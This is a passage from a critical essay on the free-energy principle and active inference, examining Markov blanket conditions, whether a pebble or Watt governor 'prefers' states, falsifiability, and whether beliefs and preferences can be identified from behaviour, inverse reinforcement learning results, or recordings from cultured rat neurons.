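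Friston and colleagues answer that the size of the divergence does not matter, even if it is enormous. If the divergence is the same everywhere, free energy and surprise have the same slopes, so the system moves the same way whichever we use. They admit that nothing guarantees that the divergence is constant, and say that in practice modellers try to keep it small.

This answer preserves the equations but weakens the attribution. Suppose we interpret the core as encoding an air temperature 10 degrees higher than the correct estimate. The divergence is then 100 nats at every reading, so the slopes and the pebble's motion are unchanged. By the reply's standard, the pebble approximates inference under either interpretation, even though the two beliefs differ by 10 degrees.

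### How many systems meet the conditions?

*A Rosetta Stone Hypothesis for Neurophenomenology* (2024) attributes belief updating to a wide variety of physical entities and says that the supporting results hold under "mild regularity conditions". A test on simple systems suggests that some of these conditions are quite restrictive.

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) studied linear systems whose parts influence one another weakly. These are about the simplest systems that can stay out of equilibrium, as living things do, and their steady states can be calculated exactly. The researchers assumed sparse coupling and calculated when the other conditions would follow.

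The blanket always holds if the calculation includes only the direct effect of each coupling. A more accurate calculation adds products of couplings, and the blanket then generally fails when the same blanket states influence both the inside and the outside. An animal has this structure if its movements change its surroundings and its nervous system also registers those movements. Exceptions include systems in which weak influence runs round the loop in only one direction, and systems whose coefficients happen to cancel.

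The condition that forbids circulation between different kinds of state is harder to meet. Even in the rougher calculation, it holds only if every influence between blocks has an equal influence in return, as heat exchange does in the pebble. Organisms typically affect their surroundings without an equal effect in return. Aguilera and colleagues conclude that the conditions hold only in "a very narrow space of parameters". They found similar problems with the looser form in the 2021 reply, which permits some circulation.

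*On Bayesian Mechanics* acknowledges that the boundaries in some of the more interesting cases are not strict Markov blankets, and appeals to a conjecture that any large enough system has at least a weak one. This fits the calculations for weak couplings, where the terms that break the blanket are small. But a theory of approximate blankets must also establish how far the inference reading survives the approximation. Aguilera and colleagues expect stronger or nonlinear coupling to make the problem worse, but they leave the question open because some work on chaotic oscillators suggests the opposite.

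Their other main objection applies even when every blanket condition holds. The derivation treats the change in an average as though it were the average of the changes, and in the pebble the two differ. When the outer layer is at 2 degrees, our best estimate of the air's temperature is 1 degree. The outer layer is then cooling, on average, by 1 degree per unit of time, so our estimate of the air falls by half a degree in the same time. But the air's average rate of change, given that outer-layer temperature, is 2 − 2 × 1, which is zero.

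The zero comes from pooling every occasion on which the outer layer reads 2 degrees, whatever happened before. The falling estimate comes from following the system forward from that reading. Aguilera and colleagues simulated both quantities in small systems and found that they differed even with very little noise. In another example, the system spirals in towards its resting point while the average flow points away from it.

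Friston, Da Costa and Parr had already said that the inference appears "only in expectation". They compared this to neuroscience experiments that average a brain's responses over many presentations of a stimulus. Aguilera and colleagues prefer a comparison with evolution, where a population's behaviour might maximise fitness on average but this would tell us little about what one animal will do next. The evolutionary comparison is more relevant to preferences, because we usually attribute a preference to a particular lizard to explain what that lizard did.

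### Paths instead of states

A later formulation avoids several of these difficulties by dropping the steady-state assumption. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* assigns probabilities to whole trajectories over a short period. It requires the inside and outside to have independent paths given the blanket's entire path, rather than independent states given the blanket's present values.

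With separate random fluctuations, sparse coupling is enough to guarantee this. The blanket's path includes the shared history that caused the earlier problem, so the two definitions of a blanket now agree. The formulation doesn't need the limits on circulation. It also doesn't require the system to settle into a steady state, so it can apply to creatures that grow, age and die. It partly solves the problem about averages too. In large systems with negligible fluctuations, the actual path is the most probable path, so the individual case matches the typical one. In noisier systems, the most probable path still describes only an average over repetitions.

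The step from internal paths to beliefs still rests on a definition. The internal path must correspond one-to-one with the blanket's path, and for nonlinear systems the only support for this is that many maps between spaces of paths are one-to-one. Where the correspondence exists, the paper defines the encoded belief as the correct distribution over external paths. Biehl and colleagues had observed that defining the belief this way makes the free energy lemma trivially true. So the path version escapes the counterexamples largely by claiming less. *On Bayesian Mechanics* itself notes that this version does not specify the form of the flow.

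The meaning of "preference" also changes. The path paper suggests that one can interpret a system's most probable paths as its "preferred trajectories". By that definition, a pebble follows its preferred trajectory both when it rolls down a hill and when someone throws it back up.

The paper tries to exclude some objects. It calls a particle inert if it has no active states, and argues that nobody could observe whether such a particle minimises free energy, because its internal dynamics would never show on the outside. It concludes that its definitions rule out panpsychism. But heat from the pebble's core passes through the inner layer to the outer layer and then to the air, so the pebble formally has an active state and is not inert. To describe agents, the paper uses a narrower class of "strange" particles, which look as if they infer their own actions.

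### What the description adds to a pebble and a governor

The equations for heat exchange already predict how the pebble's temperatures will change, apart from random fluctuations. Describing the core as inferring the air's temperature adds no predictions, but it does draw attention to a real correlation, which somebody could use to estimate the air's temperature from the core's. Friston, Da Costa and Parr make a similar point about a mercury thermometer, which can be treated as either a physical system responding to forces or something that infers the temperature. They argue that the second description is useful to someone who wants to build a thermometer. That is a good reason for an engineer to use it, but it doesn't require the thermometer to have beliefs.

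The Watt governor is a harder case because it seems to have the goal of keeping a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine spins a pair of weighted arms linked to the steam valve. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and rise, which narrows the valve and slows the engine. Philosophers often cite the governor as an example of a device that regulates something without representing it.

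Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the Eye of the Beholder*, described the Watt governor in terms of active inference. They identified a generative model of the steam engine and derived equations for "perception" and "action" that reduce prediction error. They concluded that the model is an implicit description for an observer and need not be a representation inside the governor. They worried that virtually any system can be described this way, which would limit how much such descriptions can explain about cognition, but they still valued active inference as a mathematical tool.

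Once we know how the governor works, attributing a preference to it explains little more, as a change of load shows. Suppose the governor holds an engine at 100 revolutions a minute. Under a heavier load, the valve must stay further open, so the arms must hang lower, and a simple governor settles at a lower speed, say 95. As with the robot in the cellar, a modeller's target could stay at 100 while the steady-state preference moved to 95. We can explain the drop to 95 by the weights and the linkage without deciding which speed the governor prefers.

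The governor differs from the pebble in an important mechanical respect. It controls a supply of steam with far more energy than it takes to move the valve, whereas the pebble only exchanges heat with its neighbours. Both have a downhill flow on surprise, so that flow cannot be what makes the governor look purposeful.

### Too many things or too few

Under loose conditions, the derivation covers nearly everything. *On Bayesian Mechanics* accepts this, and applies the principle to human beings, to patterns in chemical reactions, and to stones "on some permissible time-scale". It also says that its framework cannot conclusively distinguish living systems from non-living ones, or conscious systems from non-conscious ones. The philosopher Kathryn Nave bases an argument against free-energy accounts of life on this kind of triviality.

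Under strict conditions, the theory may exclude the things it was meant to explain. The pebble's exchanges of heat are symmetrical, so it meets these conditions exactly. An animal that senses in one direction and acts in another usually does not, at least among the linear systems that Aguilera and colleagues studied. As a test for preferences, these conditions would therefore favor stones over lizards.

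One way to exclude stones might be to limit the principle by size. In a footnote to their 2022 derivation, Friston and colleagues say that it applies straightforwardly only where internal states and active states each outnumber sensory states, which they describe as large particles with nontrivial internal dynamics. But a real pebble has far more atoms inside it than on its surface, so counting states does not obviously exclude it. Further conditions could, such as a requirement that the system model the consequences of its own actions. Those conditions would then be what distinguishes agents from stones, and we would need to defend them separately.

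A concept can apply to everything and still be informative. Everything around us has mass, but it is informative to say that a pebble has a mass of 40 grams, because it could have had a different one. Likewise, we can learn where a system spends its time from its steady-state density. The problem is calling that density a preference. If every system that persists has a preference in this sense, then saying that the lizard prefers to be warm adds nothing to saying that it tends to be warm.

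### Does a principle need to be falsifiable?

Defenders usually compare the free-energy principle to the principle of least action and reply that a principle need not be falsifiable if the models built on it are. *On Bayesian Mechanics* adds a middle layer, the equations of motion that scientists derive with a principle's help. These equations become an empirical theory, testable by experiment, only when scientists tie their terms to measurable quantities. Friston and colleagues concede in their 2022 derivation that the principle is probably not useful by itself.

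This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that an unfalsifiable principle must be bad science. But if a model of lizard behaviour could fail without counting against the principle, its success isn't evidence for the principle either, which the principle's defenders do not always take into account. The credit belongs to the particular generative model and to whatever led the researcher to choose it.

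The comparison with least action is also weaker than it looks. A physicist finds the path of a ball by subtracting potential energy from kinetic energy and looking for the path that makes the total over time stationary. The physicist can write down those energies without knowing the ball's path, and the same law of gravity gives the potential energy for the next ball and for the Moon. In the free-energy derivation, the action of a path measures how far the motion departs from the flow f (setting aside a small correction), so the path of least action is the one that follows f. Since this action is built from the equations of motion, we cannot discover those equations by minimising it.

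A closer parallel to classical mechanics would be a generative model that researchers fixed in advance and applied to many different animals. Such a model could fail, and its success would be impressive. The general derivation does not provide such a model.

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy (2021), in *Self-supervision, normativity and the free energy principle*, defends the principle on different grounds. He reads it as an analysis of what it is for a self-organising system to exist, which explains why experiments cannot refute it. He argues that it is still worth believing because it shows how a system could learn and correct its errors without a teacher. On his account, the standard for the system's beliefs comes from the conditions of its own existence. The principle can guide more specific theories by requiring them to allow for this kind of self-supervision.

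Hohwy defends the principle as a conceptual analysis, which can be illuminating even if it seems tautological. But his defence depends on the word "self-organising". The pebble's temperatures meet the mathematical conditions, yet the pebble doesn't learn or correct errors. If self-supervision makes the analysis interesting, we need an account of which systems have it, because a steady-state density with a blanket does not guarantee it.

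In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, the researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) calls the principle an unfalsifiable tautology. He argues that he can therefore ignore it, since anything that follows from it must also follow from the premises used to prove it. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* responds with a passage from *On Bayesian Mechanics*. The passage says that experiments are used to weigh the evidence for particular models, and that it is a striking empirical fact that physical systems conform to the mechanical theories derived from such principles, which is a separate matter from whether the mathematics is consistent.

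If Byrnes's argument were a reason to ignore the principle altogether, it would also be a reason to ignore mathematical theorems, which all follow from their premises but still save mathematicians a great deal of work. Whether the principle saves work for people who study brains or build robots is a practical question. The reply's comparison of active inference to Newtonian mechanics, which remains useful despite its limits, is a reasonable argument that it does. The reply's appeal to a striking empirical fact is less persuasive. When a system conforms to the principle because of how we have defined its beliefs, its conformity is unsurprising, and when the definitions allow a system not to conform, Aguilera and colleagues found that many simple systems don't.

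## Can beliefs and preferences be told apart from behaviour?

If a successful prediction supports a particular generative model and not the principle behind it, how researchers arrive at that model is important. With a living subject, they usually fit the model to data by recording what the subject saw and did, then looking for the beliefs and preferences that would make those responses most likely. This is an inverse problem, because it works backwards from effects to causes.

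The lizard that goes east unless the glow is right more than 70% of the time shows why beliefs and preferences are hard to tell apart. We could infer that it has a prior of 0.7 for an eastern sun only by assuming that both kinds of mistake are equally bad for it. A lizard that thought the two faces equally likely, but lost 7/3 times as much by missing an eastern sun as by missing a western one, would make exactly the same choices, however reliable the glow. Tripling the loss for missing a western sun would not distinguish the two lizards, because it would shift their choices equally. We therefore cannot determine from this experiment whether a belief or a preference makes the lizard favour the east.

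### How beliefs and values trade off

Statisticians call a model's parameter identifiable if different values of it would produce different data. Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, show exactly how identifiability can fail. They consider an observer who receives a noisy measurement x of some quantity s and reports the estimate ŝ with the lowest expected loss. To find it, the observer adds up the following product over every possible value of s and picks the ŝ that makes the total smallest:

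likelihood(x | s) × prior(s) × loss(s, ŝ)

The best estimate for a given measurement depends only on the product of the prior, the likelihood and the loss. We can multiply the prior by one function of s, the likelihood by a second and the loss by a third without changing that estimate, as long as the three functions multiply to the same positive constant at every s. The two lizards are an example where the likelihood stays fixed, and infinitely many lizards with priors and losses between theirs would make the same estimate.

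| Explanation of the eastern bias | Prior (east, west) | Loss from missing the sun (east, west) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.7, 0.3 | 1, 1 | 0.7, 0.3 |
| Some of each | 0.6, 0.4 | 1.17, 0.75 | 0.7, 0.3 |
| Preference | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.4, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.3 |

In practice, experimenters restrict the forms of the three functions. They may assume a particular kind of sensory noise or that people adopt the loss function implied by the task's rewards, or they may take extra measurements in a separate experiment. To work out how well such constraints succeed, Acerbi and colleagues specified an observer with known settings, then calculated which other settings would fit that observer's responses almost as well.

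Acerbi and colleagues' first case was a timing task, in which people see two flashes and click a mouse to reproduce the interval between them. The simulated observer completed 500 trials with short intervals (494 to 847 milliseconds) and 500 with long ones (847 to 1,200). The recovered priors had roughly the right average but were usually too narrow. The analysis had not correctly separated sensory noise from motor noise, and an error about sensory noise distorts the prior that the model needs to explain the same responses. Running twice as many trials with short intervals alone improved the result only slightly. Measuring motor noise separately removed most of the problem. The width of the loss function remained hard to determine, and Acerbi and colleagues suggest that claims about which loss function people use in this task need independent support.

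The analysis did better in the second case, which involved judging speed, and recovered the observer's prior with good accuracy. Earlier research had concluded that people expect things to move slowly, and that this expectation influences how fast a moving object looks. The observer judged speeds at two levels of contrast, with more sensory noise at low contrast. An observer relies more on the prior when the senses are less reliable, so comparing the two conditions helps to reveal the prior.

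So the general trade-off does not ruin every experiment. But the calculations assume that the observer is Bayesian and differs from the fitted model only in its parameter values. They show what a careful experimenter could learn about such an observer, but do not establish whether people fit that description.

### Choosing among the answers

Daunizeau and colleagues state that more than one pair of beliefs and loss function always fits a subject's behaviour, but they offer a method for choosing one. The experimenter writes down a perceptual model, which describes how the subject thinks sensory input arises, and a response model, which uses a loss function to turn the resulting beliefs into decisions. Both models have adjustable parameters. The experimenter puts a prior on those parameters and uses approximate Bayesian inference to find their most probable values. The method therefore involves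 two sets of priors, the subject's about the world and the experimenter's about the subject.

One of their examples shows when data can tell beliefs and preferences apart. A subject has to estimate the mean of a noisy signal from as few samples as possible. We do not know how firmly the subject expected the mean to be near zero, or how much the subject minds taking another sample. Suppose the noise has a variance of one, and the loss is the squared error plus a fixed amount per sample. If the subject's initial expectation counts for as much as two extra samples with a value of zero, and each real sample adds 0.01 to the loss, the subject should stop after eight samples. The subject should also stop after eight if the expectation counts for as much as four extra samples and each real one adds about 0.007.

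The subject's estimate can separate the belief from the cost, even though the number of samples cannot. If the eight samples average 3, the first subject will report 2.4 and the second will report 2. If the samples average zero, both will report zero, and the estimate won't distinguish them either. Daunizeau and colleagues therefore recommend using strong signals in such an experiment.

The method's answer depends on the form of the two models, the experimenter's priors and the design of the experiment. When the design can't separate the effects of two parameters, the experimenter's priors determine how the method divides the effect between them. This can be hard to notice, because the method returns a single best estimate whether or not the effects can be separated. Daunizeau and colleagues point out that experimenters can check for the problem before collecting any data. If two parameters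 are strongly correlated in the experimenter's posterior, the data constrain some combination of them better than either one alone.

### Strong preferences or consistent choices

Active inference has a trade-off of its own, between how strongly an agent prefers an outcome and how consistently it acts on its preferences (its precision). *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) scores a policy, up to a constant, by the average log-preference for its outcomes plus the information it is expected to provide. The log-odds of choosing one policy over another are the difference between their scores multiplied by the precision.

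Suppose a lizard can go to a rock or a log, each leads to one outcome with certainty, and neither provides any information. If the log-preference for the rock's outcome is higher by 1 and the precision is 2, the log-odds of choosing the rock are 2, which is a probability of 0.881. A log-preference gap of 2 with a precision of 1 gives the same probability.

We cannot tell which model is right from any number of these choices, but the method of Daunizeau and colleagues would still produce an estimate. Suppose a modeller puts bell-shaped priors on the logarithms of the two parameters, both centred on a value of 1. If the priors are equally wide, the best estimate is 1.41 for both precision and gap. If the prior for precision is three times as wide, the best estimate becomes 1.87 for precision and 1.07 for the gap, and further choices would not change either set of estimates.

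Changing the task can separate the models. Suppose going to the log also provides 0.5 nats of information, perhaps because the lizard can see from there where the sun will fall next.

| Task | Precision 2, gap 1 | Precision 1, gap 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither option informative | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Log provides 0.5 nats of information | 0.731 | 0.818 |

The figures are the probability of choosing the rock. Information lowers the log-odds from 2 to 1 in the first model and from 2 to 1.5 in the second. If adding 0.5 nats lowers the log-odds by 1, the precision is 2 and the gap is therefore 1. We would need between 150 and 200 choices in the second task for an 80% chance of telling the models apart at the 5% significance level.

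Some real tasks include this kind of option. *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry*, a worked example of how to fit these models, uses a maze with a reward in one of two upper arms. The simulated agent can first visit a lower arm, where a cue reveals which upper arm has the reward.

This solution assumes that every agent values a nat of information exactly as much as a unit of log-preference. *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making* (2025) instead gives each of the three terms in its version of expected free energy a separate weight for each participant. If the lizard's interest in information and its precision could both vary, the ambiguity would return. A lizard with a precision of 1, a gap of 2 and twice the usual interest in information would choose the rock with probability 0.881 in the first task and 0.731 in the second, just like the lizard with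 a precision of 2 and a gap of 1. The modeller therefore has to choose something to serve as the fixed unit.

Grimbly and colleagues studied a related ambiguity between perception and preference. Their simulated agent lives on a grid and dies if it runs too low on food, water or oxygen. In one version, the agent gets more precise signals about whichever bodily need seems most urgent. (This precision is different from the precision of choice.) In another, its preference for food or water grows with its hunger or thirst. Both changes improved average survival across 72 new grid layouts, so we can't tell from better survival which one an agent has.

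Other measurements did help to distinguish the two mechanisms. The more reliable signals mostly made the agent less uncertain about its body, and the changing preferences mostly kept its needs further from the lethal limits. Survival is a crude summary of behaviour, and an observer who recorded every move might distinguish them better. Grimbly and colleagues note that they compared only two mechanisms and did not formally test whether the parameters were identifiable.

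### Testing the method on simulated people

Researchers usually check these models with a test called parameter recovery. They simulate a subject's behaviour using chosen parameter values, fit the model to that behaviour, and see whether they get the original values back. If a task cannot separate precision from preference, the test should show it.

*Long-term stability of computational parameters during approach-avoidance conflict* (Smith, Kirlic and colleagues, 2021), a clinical study, did this for a preference and a precision. Participants moved a figure along a runway with nine positions. Moving towards one end made an unpleasant picture and sound more likely but also offered 2, 4 or 6 points. One model parameter represented how much a person disliked the unpleasant stimulus relative to points, and another, called decision uncertainty, represented how inconsistent their choices were.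 Over 46 combinations of values, true and recovered values correlated at 0.90 for the dislike and 0.94 for decision uncertainty.

Varying the points makes this possible. If someone avoids the picture for 4 points but accepts it for 6, then roughly 4 to 6 points make up for seeing it. A sharper change in their choices between those offers indicates more consistency. But the model fixes how much people value the points, so the points serve as the unit. Patients with substance use disorders had higher decision uncertainty than healthy participants. In this model, that could mean they were less sure what to do, or that everything on offer mattered less to them.

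A high correlation in simulations also does not guarantee a stable measurement of a person. When Smith and colleagues retested 325 participants after a year, the reliability of the estimates, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.52 for the dislike and 0.46 for decision uncertainty. In a separate group of 30 healthy people who repeated the task after two or three weeks, it was 0.84 and 0.54. Some people may have changed over the year, but a single session is still a poor basis for attributing a lasting preference to someone.

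More recent studies have had mixed results. *When Feedback Matters* (2026), an active inference study of memory for spoken and written words, recovered two parameters with correlations of 0.964 and 0.958 between true and fitted values over 81 combinations. These parameters belonged to the likelihood, though, so the result doesn't show whether preferences can be recovered. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation* (2026) simulated 1,000 agents in a preference task with three scaling factors. The correlations were 0.91, 0.57 and 0.04, so the last factor could hardly be recovered at all. In *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026), adding noise to simulated actions made it harder to recover both the bias and the noise in an agent's senses.

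Researchers can also test whether their methods pick the right model from several candidates. *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (2025) simulated experiments with each of its models, fitted every model to each set of results and counted how often the correct one came out best. The fullest active inference model often ranked below simpler versions of itself, even on data it had generated. So if a simpler version ranks higher on real data, that is weak evidence against the fuller one.

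All these tests use simulated subjects that fit the assumed model perfectly, so a researcher could recover both parameters of the runway model exactly even if no person had ever chosen that way. Comparing models on real data partly addresses this problem. *The neural correlates of novelty and variability* compares active inference with two kinds of reinforcement learning on each participant's choices. However, such a comparison can only identify the best of the models included.

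### Preferences that the likelihood rules out

So far we have assumed that an agent can have any preferences, whatever it believes about how observations arise. Champion, Bowman and colleagues show in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* that this assumption does not always hold. If a model has preferences over both hidden states and observations, and links them by its own likelihood, the preferred probability of each observation must equal its average probability across the states, weighted by how strongly the agent prefers each state.

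Their example has two states and two observations. We can call the states sun and shade and the observations warmth and cold, with warmth having a probability of 0.6 in the sun and 0.4 in the shade. Suppose we want the agent to prefer warmth with a probability of 0.8. Even an agent that preferred the sun with certainty would prefer warmth with a probability of only 0.6. Solving for the state preferences that would give 0.8 yields a probability of 2 for the sun and −1 for the shade, which is impossible. Only preferences for warmth between 0.4 and 0.6 are coherent here, so the log-preference gap between warmth and cold cannot exceed ln 1.5, or 0.405 nats.

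The original lizard, which believes warmth has probability 0.95 in the sun and 0.45 in the shade, can coherently give warmth a preferred probability of 0.9, because that corresponds to a preferred probability of 0.9 for the sun. It could not give warmth 0.99, because the sun would then need a preferred probability of 1.08. Beliefs therefore limit how strong preferences can be, and any choices more consistent than that limit allows must come from higher precision.

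This could help tell beliefs and preferences apart, but only for a modeller who has a reason to link the two kinds of preference. Champion and colleagues point out that working programs normally use only one kind and run without trouble. If each state always produces an observation that no other state produces, the link imposes no restriction.

### Limits that more data cannot remove

A similar problem arises in machine learning, where researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The reward function assigns a numerical reward to each step the agent takes. Researchers in the field have proved how much ambiguity about this function remains even when the observer has unlimited data.

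In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) assume that the observer knows how the environment works and how the agent chooses. An agent that always chooses optimally reveals less about its preferences than one that follows a rule like the softmax rule of active inference. If the lizard always goes to the rock, we learn only that it prefers the rock, but if it goes 88% of the time and we know its precision, we also learn how strongly it prefers the rock.

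Even then, two kinds of ambiguity remain. One is potential shaping, which moves rewards around in time without changing their discounted total. Suppose a reward one step later is worth 0.9 of a reward now. We could give the lizard 0.9 for arriving at the rock, subtract 0.1 for each further step it stays there and subtract 1 when it leaves. After discounting, these amounts add up to zero however long it stays, so they don't change its choices.

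When a step has uncertain results, only the average reward affects choice, so different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. If a rock is warm nine times in ten, a lizard that gets a reward of 1 when the rock is warm and nothing when it is cold averages 0.9. A lizard that gets nothing when the rock is warm and 9 when it is cold also averages 0.9, so both choose the rock equally often. But if the weather changes and the rock is warm only half the time, the first lizard's average falls to 0.5 and the second's rises to 4.5. Skalse and colleagues prove in general that a reward function can fit behaviour perfectly in one environment and still be almost unconstrained wherever a new environment works differently.

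Active inference models usually avoid this second ambiguity by assuming that warmth has the same value wherever it occurs. The lizard can also get warm in the shade, though less often, so its choice between sun and shade shows whether it prefers warmth to cold. Skalse and colleagues note that the ambiguity also disappears for simpler reward functions that don't depend on what a step leads to. They also prove that combining two sources of data reduces ambiguity whenever each resolves something the other doesn't, and they suggest observing the agent in several environments.

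That advice fails if we do not know how the agent chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. A lizard that seeks warmth competently behaves exactly like one that wants to be cold but always chooses the worst action for getting cold. Observing the lizards in more environments does not help, because the second one chooses the worst action in all of them.

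Preferring the simplest explanation does not help either. The incompetent lizard's description is about as short as the competent one's, since it only adds two minus signs. Other short descriptions resemble the two recipes that make any behaviour optimal, and treat the lizard as indifferent to everything or as rewarded for whatever it does. (The argument assumes a reasonable programming language for measuring simplicity, because a contrived language could make any description short.)

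Active inference avoids this result by fixing the planner. It assumes that agents choose policies with low expected free energy and that precision is positive. A precision of −2, a log-preference gap of −1 and an aversion to information would give the same probabilities as before, 0.881 and 0.731. We did not learn from the lizard's choices that its precision is positive, though the assumption seems obviously right. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this normative, and argue that people must share some of them, since we often agree about what others want and when they are irrational.

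It is harder to say what happens when the assumed planner, the model of how preferences produce behaviour, is only nearly right. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no such model of humans will ever be free of error, except perhaps in very narrow domains. They observe that this matters less for getting a machine to imitate a person than for learning the person's motives. Psychiatrists who use active inference to characterise patients have the second aim.

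### What behaviour can settle

If we accept a family of models, we can infer from a subject's choices which outcomes they prefer and at what rate they will trade one for another, such as points for unpleasant pictures. These exchange rates stay the same if we double every preference and halve the precision.

To separate a belief from a preference, we usually have to change the environment. We could keep the lizard beside a boulder where the sun falls equally often on both faces. Once it has learned this, an eastern bias that came from a belief should fade, and one that came from a larger loss should remain. We can separate preference from habit in a similar way. A lizard with no preference would still choose the rock with probability 0.881 if its prior over policies gave the rock that probability. If we cool the rock, warm the log and let the lizard find out, it will keep choosing the rock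 if it is acting from habit but switch to the log if it prefers warmth. Without such changes, a modeller has to rule out some possibilities in advance. *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* (2025), which fits preferences, habits and precision together, does this by constraining the model's structure.

Sometimes a different kind of data is more useful than a different environment. In the timing task, measuring motor noise separately resolved the ambiguity. *Understanding mechanisms of voluntary engagement of mental effort using active inference* (2026) fits its four parameters to people's response times as well as their choices, which helps if the parameters affect the two differently. Neural recordings might also help if we knew what to look for.

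There can be a fact about an agent's preference even when we cannot identify it from behaviour. A programmer can write one agent with a precision of 2 and a gap of 1, and another with a precision of 1 and a gap of 2. In a task without information, nobody could tell them apart by watching, but their programs contain different numbers and the agents would behave differently in other tasks.

In other cases there is no difference to find. Adding 5 to every log-preference changes no choice in any environment, and for most purposes we can treat it like a change from Celsius to Fahrenheit. If a difference between two descriptions would not affect behaviour in any circumstances, and nothing inside the system corresponds to it, it is hard to see what there is to dispute.

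The opposite mistake is to treat an identifiable preference as a real one. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 88.1% of the time. If we model the coin as choosing between heads and tails, with the precision fixed at 1, its log-preference for heads over tails is 2. This parameter is identifiable even though the coin doesn't want to land heads. We could recover it from simulated tosses and, with enough real ones, estimate it as accurately as we liked.

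## Can recordings from neurons show that a preference is encoded?

Nothing in the bent coin corresponds to its log-preference of 2, whereas a programmed agent does contain such a number, and we can read it in the code. For an animal, the nearest equivalent to reading the code would be recording from its neurons. Such recordings could distinguish two lizards that behave identically but differ in their beliefs and preferences. We would first need a theory of which physical quantities in a nervous system represent beliefs and which represent preferences.

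### How a threshold can play the role of a prior

Isomura and colleagues proposed such a theory in *Canonical neural networks perform active inference*. A single model neuron illustrates the main idea. Its firing rate, x, runs from 0 to 1. Input from other cells pushes the rate up or down, a leak pulls it back towards the middle, and a threshold term, h, makes the neuron more or less excitable. The rate settles where

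ln(x / (1 − x)) = weighted input + h

Bayes' rule for a cause that is either present or absent has the same form:

ln(posterior odds) = ln(likelihood ratio) + ln(prior odds)

We can therefore read the firing rate as the probability that the cause is present, the input as the evidence and h as the prior. Suppose the evidence favours the cause by four to one. With a prior of 0.5, the neuron settles at 0.8. Raising h by ln 4 is like raising the prior to 0.8, and the neuron settles at 0.94. Lowering h by ln 4 is like lowering the prior to 0.2, and it settles at 0.5. (In the full model, the threshold also includes terms that depend on the strengths of the synapses.)

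The general result covers networks with a middle layer, whose neurons influence one another, and an output layer that selects actions. Isomura and colleagues integrate the equation for the neurons' activity to find a cost function that the activity reduces. They assume that changes in the synapses reduce the same function. This function matches, term by term, the variational free energy of a generative model with binary hidden states, apart from terms that become negligible over time. Activity corresponds to beliefs about the current state, synaptic strengths to beliefs about how the world works, and thresholds to priors.

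The match is algebraic, but whether real neurons belong to this class of networks is an empirical question. The theory assumes that a neuron's firing rate is an S-shaped function of its summed input, that activity and learning reduce the same cost function, and that a chemical modulator changes the output synapses after a delay. The shared cost function is the most restrictive assumption, because it means that how the neurons respond determines how their synapses learn. Isomura and colleagues treat the resulting learning rule as a key prediction.

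The thresholds represent priors over states and decisions, whereas the agent's preferences are in a "risk function", which the modulator carries. In a simulated maze, the agent had to reach the right-hand edge. The modulator strengthened the synapses involved in recent decisions if the agent had moved right, and weakened them if it had not. Isomura and colleagues also tried raising the prior probability of decisions that included a step to the right. This helped the agent early in training, but later made it favour moving right even as it approached a wall. That prior is more like a habit than a preference for reaching the edge. *Transferring active inference to newly encountered prism-shifted environments*, which simulates reaching with an arm, also puts the goal in the risk function, as the distance from a target.

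Even an accurate measurement of a neuron's threshold may not show whether it reflects a belief or a preference. Suppose a neuron sends the lizard east whenever the log of the evidence for an eastern sun, plus a constant of ln(7/3), is above zero. Either of the earlier explanations of the eastern bias, the belief or the preference, would produce that constant. To decide between them, we would need to know what else in the animal depends on the same quantity.

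### Rat neurons that separated two sources

Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, tested the theory on cortical neurons from rat embryos, grown on dishes with 64 electrodes. Two hidden sources switched on and off at random, and a computer converted them into electrical pulses at 32 of the electrodes. Half of these electrodes copied source 1 with 75% probability and source 2 with 25% probability, and the other half did the reverse. The task resembles separating two voices using 32 microphones that each record a mixture. Each session had 256 patterns, one per second, followed by about four minutes of rest. Training lasted 100 sessions, or about 14 hours.

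The main results come from 30 experiments on 21 cultures. Most of the recordings date from an earlier study, *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation* (2015). During training, neurons near some electrodes came to respond mainly when source 1 was on, while neurons near other electrodes came to respond mainly when source 2 was on. The researchers call these neurons "source 1-preferring" and "source 2-preferring", meaning only that they respond more strongly to that source. A drug that blocks a receptor involved in synaptic change reduced the effect of training.

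*In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy* (Isomura and Friston, 2018) had already compared such responses with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. In the 2023 experiment, the researchers also estimated the thresholds and initial synaptic strengths from the first ten sessions and used the model to predict the results of the other 90. The error in the synaptic strengths stayed below 4%, and the researchers report predicting more than 80% of the neuronal responses in the final session. A review, *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, calls this the most direct evidence yet that such cultures perform Bayesian inference.

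The forecast is impressive, but less so once its methods are considered. The researchers calculated each strength from the share of a group's firing that coincided with pulses at a given electrode, rather than by measuring the synapses. If a group fired exactly when source 1 was on, this share would be 0.875 for half of the electrodes and 0.625 for the rest. If it ignored the sources, the share would be 0.5 throughout. Because the error is a ratio of squares, an error of 4% allows the forecast to be typically off by up to a fifth of the size of the strengths. Forecasting no learning would give an error of 24% for a culture that learned to separate the sources perfectly, and less for one that learned only partly. The researchers also sorted the electrodes into groups using averages over all 100 sessions, so the forecast concerned electrodes they had selected partly for what happened later.

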